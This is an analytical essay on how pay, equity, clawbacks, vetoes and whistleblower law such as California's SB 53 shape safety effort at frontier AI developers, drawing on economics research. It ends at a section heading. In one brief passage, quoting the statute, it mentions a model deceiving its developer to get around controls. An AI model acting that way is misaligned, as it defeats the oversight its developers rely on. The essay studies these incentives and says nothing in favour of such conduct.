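After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft said in 2024 that its senior executives' pay would depend partly on security, though this concerns computer security more than AI safety. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would decide a third of the individual part of their annual bonuses. Fintool's *Judson Althoff* gives one senior executive's terms for the 2025 fiscal year. Half his cash bonus depended on revenue and operating income, and half on goals for security, products and customers, and culture. Security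 therefore determined about a sixth of his $2.48 million target bonus, or roughly $414,000.

Althoff received 117 percent of the target amount on the financial half and almost 157 percent on the operational half. Because the operational score combines security with other goals, it doesn't show how the company rated his security work. The directors' judgement is harder to game than a count of breaches, but executives can still influence it by presenting their work well. A sixth of the cash bonus is also a small share of total pay for executives who receive large stock awards. The board had applied a blunter penalty in the 2024 fiscal year, when it roughly halved the cash bonus of the chief executive, Satya Nadella, at his request.

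Frontier developers have published little about comparable arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received pay worth $17.96 million in 2025, more than half of it in restricted stock units. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports two conditions for these units to turn into shares, the passage of time and the approval of the company's listing documents, neither of which depends on safety.

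Boards also differ in whether anyone independent could add a safety condition to executive pay. At Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan chairs the committee that oversees executive pay and also sits on the board's safety and risk committee. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to use an exemption from the usual requirement for an independent pay committee, according to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*.

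### Equity

Frontier developers pay their staff heavily in shares. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity after its listing. That averages about $44 million each, but if the total includes the seven co-founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

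Staff paid in shares gain from anything that raises the company's value. They therefore have some reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but shares can't fall below zero, so staff don't bear the further harm to everyone else. In a hypothetical example, a company is worth $100 billion, and delaying a model by two months would lower its share price by 3 percent but cut the chance of a disastrous accident by one percentage point. The accident would wipe out the company and do $500 billion of damage to other people.

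An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $300,000 from the delay and gain $100,000 in expected value from the lower risk of ruin, so the employee is $200,000 better off if the company releases the model at once. Shareholders together would lose $2 billion from waiting, but other people would gain $5 billion in expected value. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to oppose a delay that is worth $3 billion overall. Anyone who plans to sell shares soon also gains if bad news comes out after the sale.

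### Deferred pay and clawback

Deferred pay gives an employer time to see whether work holds up before paying for it, and a clawback lets the employer demand back money already paid. Both reward several years without serious failures, which suits safety work better than an annual bonus does.

Banks have the most experience with bonuses that are deferred and can be reclaimed. British regulators introduced a pay code after the 2008 financial crisis and later tightened it. From 2016, senior managers at large banks had to wait seven years for the last part of a deferred bonus, and banks could reclaim bonuses for up to ten years in some cases. In October 2025, the regulators shortened the wait to four years, partly to make Britain a more competitive place for banks to hire.

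Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after the British code took effect, banks took less risk and contributed less to risk in the financial system, but more of their chief executives left without being forced out. Regulators were changing other bank rules in the same period, so the study is better evidence about the combined effect of these changes than about deferring pay alone. A strict pay rule at AI companies may also drive away the people whose conduct it is meant to improve.

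Evidence on clawbacks from American companies in many industries closely fits the multitask model. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) examined companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers did less to raise reported profits through accounting choices, which could trigger a clawback, and more through business decisions that could not, such as cutting research spending. An AI developer that reclaimed bonuses only after reportable incidents might likewise see fewer of those incidents but more problems of other kinds.

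Deferred pay is also a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Suppose skipping a check saves an engineer effort worth $30,000 to them but raises the chance of a serious accident within five years by two percentage points. If the employer has deferred $500,000 of the engineer's pay and would cancel all of it after an accident, skipping the check adds only $10,000 to the engineer's expected loss. The employer would have to put more than $1.5 million at risk to make skipping the check unattractive. The company may also be unable to tell whose omission mattered, because hundreds of people may have worked on the model.

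Share awards that vest, meaning they become the employee's property in stages, usually reward only staying in the job, although they resemble deferred pay. OpenAI has weakened even that condition: it told staff it would drop a rule requiring six months' work before any shares vested. An employee who would lose deferred pay by leaving can also join a rival that replaces it.

### Veto power

An employer that cannot measure a task can still encourage it by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why companies limit what employees may do during working hours. Giving safety staff a veto over releases works in a similar way. If engineers earn a bonus only when a model ships, and the model can't ship until the safety team approves it, the engineers gain by helping the safety team finish its work.

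Engineers can weaken a safety reviewer's veto by handing over the model just before a public launch date, or by splitting a large change into updates too small to need review. Executives can appoint a reviewer who rarely blocks a release. Pay also affects the reviewer's decisions. A reviewer with a large shareholding loses money by delaying a release, while one on a fixed salary may be too cautious, since they get little credit for approving a good model but are blamed for approving a dangerous one.

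Anthropic has put some of this power in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Another Financial Express article reports that the trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee, the kind of pay the multitask model supports. The directors will have a stronger interest in the share price. From 2027, non-employee directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, before any committee fees. This applies to Narasimhan and, unless the company makes an exception, to Chris Liddell, whom Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* names as the other member of the safety and risk committee.

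The trust's power is also limited, because the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. The equity example shows why employees might do so. But thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees' special votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away much of their stake has less personal wealth to protect, though the charity would still benefit from a higher share price.

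### How a rule changes the contract

A safety law can make safety effort easier to measure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 gives public bodies a way to check the evidence companies disclose about their safety practices. An employer can use the same evidence to set pay. Once a company promises certain tests in its published framework, a manager can see whether a team ran them. If the yearly audits in Illinois gave an employer enough confidence to raise b₂ from 0.6 to 0.8, safety effort in the model would triple from 0.133 to 0.4.

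An audit could also create a new multitask problem within safety work. Auditors can more easily check whether a company followed its procedures than whether those procedures would catch a new danger. If bonuses depend on a clean audit, staff may spend their time documenting familiar tests and neglect the search for risks that nobody has listed. An employer can reduce this problem by making the audit a minimum condition for a bonus and not paying more for a more impressive file.

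A law can also make poor safety work expensive. Suppose it raises a company's chance of receiving the maximum fine by ten percentage points. Under SB 53, which has a maximum of $1 million per violation, that adds $100,000 to the expected fine, less than one engineer's pay. Under the EU's maximum of 3 percent of revenue, it adds $150 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That gives the company good reason to pay more for safety effort, or to stop paying bonuses for early releases.

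The grounds for a fine affect whether staff report problems. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists false statements about compliance and failure to report an incident among SB 53's grounds for a penalty. An engineer who finds and promptly reports an incident therefore does not cause the employer to be fined. A law that fined companies for each incident they reported would give managers a reason to discourage staff from looking for incidents.

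Fines and clawbacks can't cover the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns and an employee can't return more than they have earned. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. For accidents on that scale, a rule has to change what people do beforehand.

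### Pay that discourages speaking out

Warning others about a danger is also safety effort, and an employer can punish it. Suppose a worker in the model's first example expects each unit of careful safety work to damage their career by 0.1, because it uncovers awkward problems. The effective reward for safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and safety effort falls from 0.133 to zero.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in February 2024, told a Senate committee that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. They also had to keep the agreement itself secret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in 2024.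 In June of that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public.

Dismissal is the other obvious threat, and its cause is often disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. In June 2026 Devin Kim, an engineer who had led work at xAI, sued the company and SpaceX. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

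Kim alleges in the complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. That wording fits California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law but not those who report legal dangers. SB 53 took effect too late to cover the dismissal.

### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act now protects any employee who reports a developer for breaking it, for example by misleading the public about its safety framework. A smaller group of "covered employees" is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act also protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

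A critical safety incident can be a death after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). LawAI thinks courts could read "responsible for" broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. Employees must decide whether to speak up before they know which reading courts will adopt.

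Critics' main objection is that the act leaves out some people and dangers. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection, although developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses. The act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk also makes it hard to judge whether a new danger qualifies. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls these definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects them to discourage people with reasonable concerns.

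The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, even if no harm has occurred yet. A comparison published by the San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far in its criticism when it lists employees as unprotected before harm occurs.

Supporters of the narrower text wanted to protect trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and officials can receive a trade secret without publishing it. The concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors from a law that covers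 these reports.

For the same reason, SB 53 would not fully protect someone in Kokotajlo's position. It forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public. The act also has no provision on taking back equity, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If an employee lost shares after reporting to the attorney general, a court might treat the loss as illegal retaliation, but someone with $2 million at stake would have to rely on that interpretation.

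The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is half a percent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A lawsuit is a greater deterrent, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Judges can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. LawAI expects employees to be able to recover damages as well, while Luskin thinks the act leaves this unclear and will cause further litigation.

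Senior managers will find it harder to hide a complaint. At least once a quarter, large developers must report employees' disclosures, and the company's response to them, to their officers and directors. They must withhold a disclosure from any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

New York relies on an existing law that protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without California's casualty threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would apply a similar standard nationwide and stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard because an employee could report a serious danger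 without first identifying a law the company had broken or estimating how many people might die.

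## How much pay staff trade for safer work

A researcher who distrusts an employer's approach to safety can move to a more careful company, even if it pays less. Economists call this pay gap a compensating differential, which is extra pay for an unattractive feature of a job or lower pay accepted for an attractive one. If researchers accept lower pay to work at more careful companies, a developer recovers some of what it spends on safety compliance through lower salaries.

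Suppose a researcher has two job offers that differ only in pay and in how long the company tests its models before release. The first company tests for months and pays $400,000 a year. The second releases quickly and pays $440,000. The researcher will take the first offer if they are willing to give up more than $40,000 a year to work for the more careful company.

How much less a careful company can pay depends on how many people it needs. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified researchers, 200 would give up $60,000 a year to work there, 300 would give up $20,000 and 500 would give up nothing. If the company pays everyone the same and needs 150 researchers, it can pay $60,000 less than its rivals. If it needs 400, it can pay only $20,000 less, because it has to attract people from the second group. If it needs 600, it has to match its rivals' pay. A careful company can therefore lose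 its discount as it grows, even if its first employees still care just as much about safety.

Careful work also has features that many researchers dislike. Tests delay releases, secrecy rules stop people from publishing, and staff have to write documentation. If a researcher values a company's caution at $30,000 a year but wants $45,000 to put up with the delays and paperwork, the careful company has to pay $15,000 a year more than its rival.

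A safety law can remove the pay gap between a company that tests thoroughly and one that doesn't. If researchers accept lower pay to work at the more careful company, that company can no longer pay less once its competitor has to test as thoroughly. If researchers mainly dislike the paperwork, the law makes every company it covers less attractive, so none has to pay more than the others, though all of them may lose people to employers outside the law.

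Strong job preferences don't always affect pay. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who want coffee in the break room and women who want tea. If both cost the employer the same, the difference in taste adds nothing to the gender pay gap. Similarly, if some researchers at AI developers strongly prefer safety work, others strongly prefer making models more capable, and there are enough jobs of each kind, the two kinds of job could pay the same even though neither group would want to swap.

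### Why simple pay comparisons mislead

Comparing pay at careful and less careful companies can hide a discount that staff accept for safer work, or even make it look like a bonus, because more able workers tend to get jobs that are both better paid and more pleasant. Equitable Growth notes that earlier research often compared workers with the same education and experience. But two people with the same degree can still differ in ability, and employers learn about that difference in interviews.

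Suppose two scientists each have one offer from a company that lets its staff publish and one from a company that doesn't. The abler scientist can earn $170,000 at the first or $190,000 at the second, and the other can earn $120,000 or $140,000. If only the abler one chooses to publish, a survey of their salaries finds $170,000 in the publishing job and $140,000 in the other. Freedom to publish then appears to raise pay by $30,000, even though each scientist would have to give up $20,000 for it.

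In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern looked at biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had received several job offers. He held ability constant by comparing the offers made to the same person, including those the person turned down. Companies that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered lower pay, but the discount appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person.

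Taking part in open science may also raise scientists' pay in Stern's comparison, because a company that does so may learn of useful discoveries earlier and share some of the profit with them. A careful AI developer might likewise win business customers who trust it and pass some of that revenue on to staff. The measured pay gap combines this effect with researchers' preferences, so it could be small even if those preferences are strong. No one seems to have done a study like Stern's on AI researchers, although many of them receive competing offers.

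Young engineers accept lower pay for some features of a job. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, high-ability graduates in startups earn roughly 20 percent less than their peers in established firms. They valued autonomy and the chance to work on new technology, which are different from safety and sometimes conflict with it. So many people wanted to join startups that the startups could pick the most talented. An attractive employer can therefore benefit by hiring better people as well as by paying less.

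### Experiments on employers' social responsibility

Researchers can keep differences in workers' ability from biasing the comparison by randomizing what applicants learn about an employer. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) did this on two websites for short-term jobs.

The first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tasks of a few minutes for small payments. Burbano posed as a company and recruited 500 American workers, of whom 434 gave usable answers. Some read about the company's gifts to charity while they waited, and a control group did not. Each then marked the payments they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute job interpreting images. A random draw set the payment, and only people who had marked that amount as acceptable could do the job. Overstating the pay they wanted could lose them the job but could not raise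 their pay, so they had good reason to answer honestly.

Workers who read the message about the charitable gifts asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents in the control group. This difference of about 12 percent was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. The message had a much larger effect on workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message cut that gap by about 6 cents. But only about 23 people in the control group had a perfect rating, so a few unusual answers could have changed this result substantially.

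For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real startup that advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a freelancing site. Some applicants read that the startup wanted to benefit the community and the environment. Among the 79 bidders, those who had read this asked for $73 on average, 44 percent less than the $131 asked by those who had not. A few very high bids in the control group account for much of the gap, which fell to about $30 when Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders. The message also promised customers excellent service, so the social goals may not explain the whole effect.

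These workers may have cared less about doing good than about getting paid. A survey after the first experiment found that workers who took the company's gifts to charity as a sign that it treated its workers well had asked for less money. Once Burbano controlled for this belief, feeling good about the company made no clear difference to the pay they asked for. An AI researcher might similarly prefer a careful company because it seems likely to keep its promises about shares and computing time. That preference would also lower the company's wage bill, but it would be weak evidence of how much the researcher values safety.

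People also give up two cents on a one-minute task more easily than $50,000 a year in salary. The experiments show that information about an employer can change how much pay people ask for, but the percentages should not be applied to an AI researcher's salary.

### Pay in sustainable firms

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2020, revised July 2026), Krueger, Metzger and Wu used official records of Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors by how environmentally sustainable they seemed, and counted the top fifth of sectors as sustainable. They then compared similar workers in the same occupation and year, such as two accountants in different sectors.

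Workers in the sustainable sectors earned about 8 percent less, and about 13 percent less in occupations that exist in almost every sector. The records include Swedish men's test results from military enlistment, so Krueger and colleagues could adjust for differences in cognitive and other skills. Workers in sustainable sectors had more education and higher scores on average, so a comparison that ignored skill would probably have understated the pay they gave up.

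Krueger and colleagues also followed people who moved between sustainable and other sectors, and found that the same person earned about 5 percent less in a sustainable one. A comparison across these movers gave almost the same figure, which suggests that hidden differences in ability do not explain the gap. The gap was about 10 percent among people who had worked in only one type of sector. Some of them may care more about the environment and so accept even lower pay to stay in a sustainable sector.

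The records offer little support for the idea that staff instead accept lower pay for shorter hours or a better career. Pay in sustainable sectors did not grow fast enough to close the gap, which persisted after more than ten years in the job. People there were, if anything, less likely to work short weeks. Within the same industry, firms with the highest environmental ratings paid about 4 percent less than their peers. Firms also paid more in years when bad news damaged their reputation, though the news covered labour disputes and poor management as well as pollution.

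The result is the best evidence here that a preference about an employer's conduct can lower ordinary salaries. It is weaker evidence that workers saw the sectors as the raters did. The raters were 27 on average, did not all live in Sweden, and gave their opinions in 2021, four years after the wage data end. AI safety is also harder for an applicant to judge than pollution. Most people have some idea whether a mine or a railway does more damage, but an applicant to an AI developer must rely largely on what the company publishes and what its staff say.

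### Pay for work seen as immoral

A developer that is careless about safety might have to pay researchers extra if they think its work is wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for such a premium in Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, from tobacco wholesaling to ordinary manufacturing, and controlled for factors such as workers' experience and industry size.

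Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 percent more. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. Schneider and colleagues chose these industries themselves, which could have biased the result, so they repeated the analysis with a list drawn up by assistants who did not know the research question. The premium was then 7.4 percent using students' ratings and 9.1 percent using ratings from a broadly representative sample. Credit companies and weapons makers may pay well for other reasons, so these figures cannot establish that immorality raises wages.

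In a laboratory experiment, Schneider and colleagues put 240 people into markets of six, where they competed for work over 15 rounds. The job was to recommend one of ten options to a client. Nine options paid the client and added a child's malaria treatment to a donation to UNICEF, while the tenth paid the client nothing and removed a treatment from the donation. Workers in some markets had to recommend a good option, while those in the others had to do a job that took the same effort but required them to recommend the bad option and state that it would save the most children.

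Pay for the honest job settled near 2.90 Swiss francs, and the dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more on average. This premium grew over the rounds, even though people who refused the dishonest job could see others earning more in each round.

Before the market opened, participants in the experiment played a game in which they could lie for personal gain at the charity's expense, and 27.5 percent did. These people offered to do dishonest work 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for everyone else. Almost everyone offered to do the honest work. Objections to dishonest work explain both this sorting and the pay premium, because people who object stay away and the employer has to pay more to fill the remaining jobs.

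But a person who worries about AI might join a reckless developer to make it safer. Schneider and colleagues tested a similar choice in a second experiment, where hired workers moved donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association. All four jobs in each market would be filled whatever anyone decided, so refusing a job prevented no harm. A hired worker could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the transfer from 0.60 to 0.40 francs. Someone who cared only about the outcome would therefore have wanted the job.

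People with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid the harmful job, seemingly because they disliked taking part in the work, whatever good they could do there. Oddly, workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than workers in a matching beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Higher wages in the harmful job may have made this easier to afford, but Schneider and colleagues are not sure. A researcher at an AI developer could have far more influence than these participants did, and so a stronger reason to join.

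### Pay at AI developers

Public figures on AI pay are too patchy to show a similar discount or premium. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic offered base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. The $555,000 that OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness is hard to compare with this, because that job leads a safety programme and the two companies compete for staff in different ways. There seems to be no published comparison of pay for safety and capability work at the same grade in one company.

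Even a fair comparison of salaries would leave out most of the money, which is in shares. The middle of Anthropic's salary range is about $362,500, so a discount of 8 percent, as in Sweden's sustainable sectors, would be $29,000 a year. Before the company listed, Mint reported that people familiar with its plans expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Shares worth $5 million at the lower valuation would be worth about $6.7 million at the higher one, a difference equal to about 57 years of the salary discount.

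Equity also makes total pay depend heavily on when someone joined. Two engineers at the same grade can have shares worth very different amounts because one joined a year earlier, at a much lower valuation. If a company built up its safety team before its product teams, its safety staff could be richer than its product staff even if it offered new safety recruits less. A useful study would compare offers made in the same month, ideally to the same person, and include the number of shares and when they vest.

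Anthropic also has little to gain from underpaying people who like its mission. Its revenue per employee was about $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi. Paying an employee $29,000 less would save less than half a percent of that. Anthropic probably gains much more if its reputation for safety helps it hire a better researcher at the going rate.

Companies in Israel were offering sought-after AI specialists 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options in September 2026, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). Candidates often chose between employers by the problems they would work on, the colleagues they could learn from and the available computing power. Safety was not among these reasons. If a careful developer gives its safety researchers less computing power than a rival would, it may have to pay them more.

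### Hiring people who believe in the mission

In the October 2026 prospectus for Anthropic's listing, the founders say their commitment to the company's mission helps attract talented staff, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the filing. They also warn that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could pull the company away from the mission and damage its culture.

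Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The term means developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but the company gives no assurance that it will achieve this. In an earlier draft, Anthropic told investors that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, Hindustan Times reported. Higher pay for researchers can therefore leave less money for safety, even if safety is why they joined.

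The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that such large financial rewards make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Fore, citing an Axios report from August 2026, writes that Anthropic addresses this in interviews by asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy.

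The interview question would sort candidates by belief only if they answered honestly, and those who want the money can easily learn the right answer. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews. A pay cut would be a more reliable test because candidates would have to give up money. If a company offered $100,000 less than its rivals, people who cared only about money would mostly go elsewhere. But the company would also lose good engineers who care about safety and have mortgages to pay, and the cut might deter few of the people it wanted to exclude when shares worth millions are at stake.

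Employees' pledges of shares to charity are better evidence of their values, since the employees give up real wealth. But a pledge shows generosity more than a preference for careful work, because an engineer could give away half their shares and still want the next model released at once.

Wealth may also change what staff will accept. A $29,000 pay cut is a noticeable part of a salary but only 0.6 percent of a $5 million shareholding. After a company goes public, an employee who is free to sell shares can more easily stay in a lower-paid safety job or leave over a disagreement. A higher salary is then less likely to keep that employee, whatever they believe. Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay, because they usually lose those shares if they leave.

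### Resignations over safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, weeks before the company published its prospectus. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He left the industry and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

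Coxon's career is a clear case of sorting by belief, since he joined the company because of its reputation and left because of how he thought it behaved. It doesn't show a pay discount, because nothing suggests that he took a lower salary to join. He also didn't move to a more careful developer. Researchers can trade pay for safety only if a safer employer will hire them, so someone who thinks every leading company is reckless can't make that trade.

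The day after the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. He shared much of Coxon's view of the danger but stayed in his job, perhaps because he was trying to make models safe, while Coxon had been making them more capable. Staying for that reason would fit the idea of joining risky work to reduce the harm, which most of the morally concerned participants in the Swiss experiment seem to have rejected.

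Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Such departures attract attention because people announce them, while researchers who never apply or who leave quietly for better pay go unnoticed. Two resignations from a company of about 5,300 people cannot show how common it is to leave over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement is stronger evidence of how much money staff will give up, since he put nearly $2 million at risk, but he did so to be free to speak after he left rather than to do safer work.

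The AI cases offer some evidence that staff choose employers by their beliefs about safety, but no good evidence that they accept lower pay to do so. These choices could matter even if they never affect salaries. If the researchers who worry most about safety avoid the least careful developers, those companies will have fewer employees who object to a rushed release. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would then make the most difference at the companies whose staff were least likely to ask for them.

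## How bidding for researchers changes the effect of a rule

Frontier developers recruit many of their researchers from one another, so a pay offer at one company can change how researchers at another divide their time. If rivals offer more for other work, they can weaken the effect of a rule that requires more safety work.

### A rival's offer

Suppose the rewards in the earlier multitask example are in millions of dollars a year. The worker gains 1 for each unit of capability effort and 0.6 for each unit of safety effort, and chooses 0.133 units of safety effort. A rival now offers 1.2 for capability and the same 0.6 for safety. If the current employer matches those terms, the worker's safety effort falls to zero, even though neither company has cut its reward for safety.

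To restore the old level, the employer has to raise the reward for safety to 0.7:

e₂ = (0.7 − 0.5 × 1.2)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.133

This raises the worker's total pay only slightly, from $1.44 million to about $1.45 million. But the employer has to measure safety effort well enough to pay more for it, and the multitask problem exists because employers usually can't measure it that well.

The employer could also leave both rates unchanged and offer a higher salary. After allowing for the effort each job takes, the rival's offer is worth about $213,000 a year more to the worker than their current job. A raise of that size would keep the worker without changing how they divide their time, because a fixed salary doesn't depend on which task they work on. Bidding therefore harms safety in this example only if companies bid with rewards for capability.

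### A legal minimum

Suppose a law ensures that each worker does at least 0.4 units of safety work. With safety fixed at that level, the worker's best capability effort is b₁ − (0.5 × 0.4), or b₁ − 0.2. In the table, the reward for safety stays at 0.6.

| Reward for capability | Safety effort, no minimum | Capability effort, no minimum | Safety effort, minimum of 0.4 | Capability effort, minimum of 0.4 |
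|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.933 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With the minimum in place, a rival's bid makes people work harder on capability but can't push their safety work below the minimum. It can still reduce any safety effort above that level. At a company that pays 0.9 for safety, the worker starts at 0.533 units of safety effort, and the same bid cuts that to 0.4.

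A law can only require effort that someone can check, so a rival's bid for researchers can still draw attention away from looking for dangers that an audit would miss. California's law is also a weak minimum because a company can promise less in the next version of its safety framework if competition for staff makes its current promises hard to keep.

### What the models of AI competition leave out

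No published economic model seems to combine AI safety rules with competition for researchers. Models of AI regulation mostly treat each company as a single decision-maker. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for example, examines minimum safety investments for a company that builds a general AI model and for the specialists that adapt it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines an AI provider and the businesses that buy access to its AI model. Those businesses bear some of the cost when the AI model is unsafe, and more competition among them generally leads to more investment in safety. Competition for researchers could easily have a different effect.

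The argument about staff therefore relies on research about banking. Like AI developers, banks compete for scarce people whose mistakes may take years to appear, and economists have modelled that competition in detail since the 2008 financial crisis. Each of the four models below depends on an assumption that may not hold at an AI developer.

### Bonuses that attract talent

In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2015) explain why employers might bid for workers with bonuses when a salary would do less damage. Workers in their model divide effort between a task the employer can measure, such as sales, and one it can't, such as teamwork or long-term investment. Effort has the same quadratic cost as in the AI example. The unmeasured task is unpaid, so workers do it only because they care about it.

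The argument runs as follows:

1. Some workers are more talented than others, but employers can't tell who they are.
2. A higher salary attracts everyone. A higher bonus on measured output appeals more to talented workers, who produce more for the same effort.
3. Competing employers raise the bonus in the contract meant for talented workers until the others no longer want that contract.
4. The bonus draws the talented workers away from the unmeasured task.

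Suppose a unit of measured or unmeasured effort is worth 1 to the employer, g is 0.5, and workers value a unit of unmeasured work at 0.5 for its own sake. The best bonus rate is then 0.5, and workers put 0.333 units of effort into each task. Now suppose a talented worker produces 0.3 more than an ordinary one with the same effort. Competition raises the talented workers' bonus rate to 0.8. Their measured effort more than doubles to 0.733, and their unmeasured effort falls to 0.133.

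The rate stops at 0.8 because an ordinary worker no longer gains by posing as a talented one. Under the talented workers' contract, an impostor would receive 0.06 more than their output justified but lose exactly as much by dividing their effort badly. This outcome holds only if talented workers are a minority, in this example fewer than about 43 percent.

An employer with no rivals instead sets the bonus for ordinary workers too low, because that lets it pay talented workers less. If a fifth of the workers in the example are talented and the employer hires both kinds, competition wastes about seven times as much as the single employer does. Bénabou and Tirole find that society does best with an intermediate amount of competition.

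In the simplest version of the model, a government can undo the damage by capping bonuses at the efficient rate. But employers may then compete with other rewards, such as weaker clawbacks or easier terms for quitting. If these attract talent more wastefully than bonuses do, the cap can leave talented workers worse off without benefiting anyone else.

The model's assumption that employers can't recognize talent may fail in AI. A laboratory can read a researcher's papers and code before making an offer. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to leading researchers at rival companies, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. A company that already knows whom it wants can offer a large salary or block of shares and doesn't need a steep bonus to sort applicants. The model probably fits recruits with a short record better than famous researchers.

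### Leaving before the risks appear

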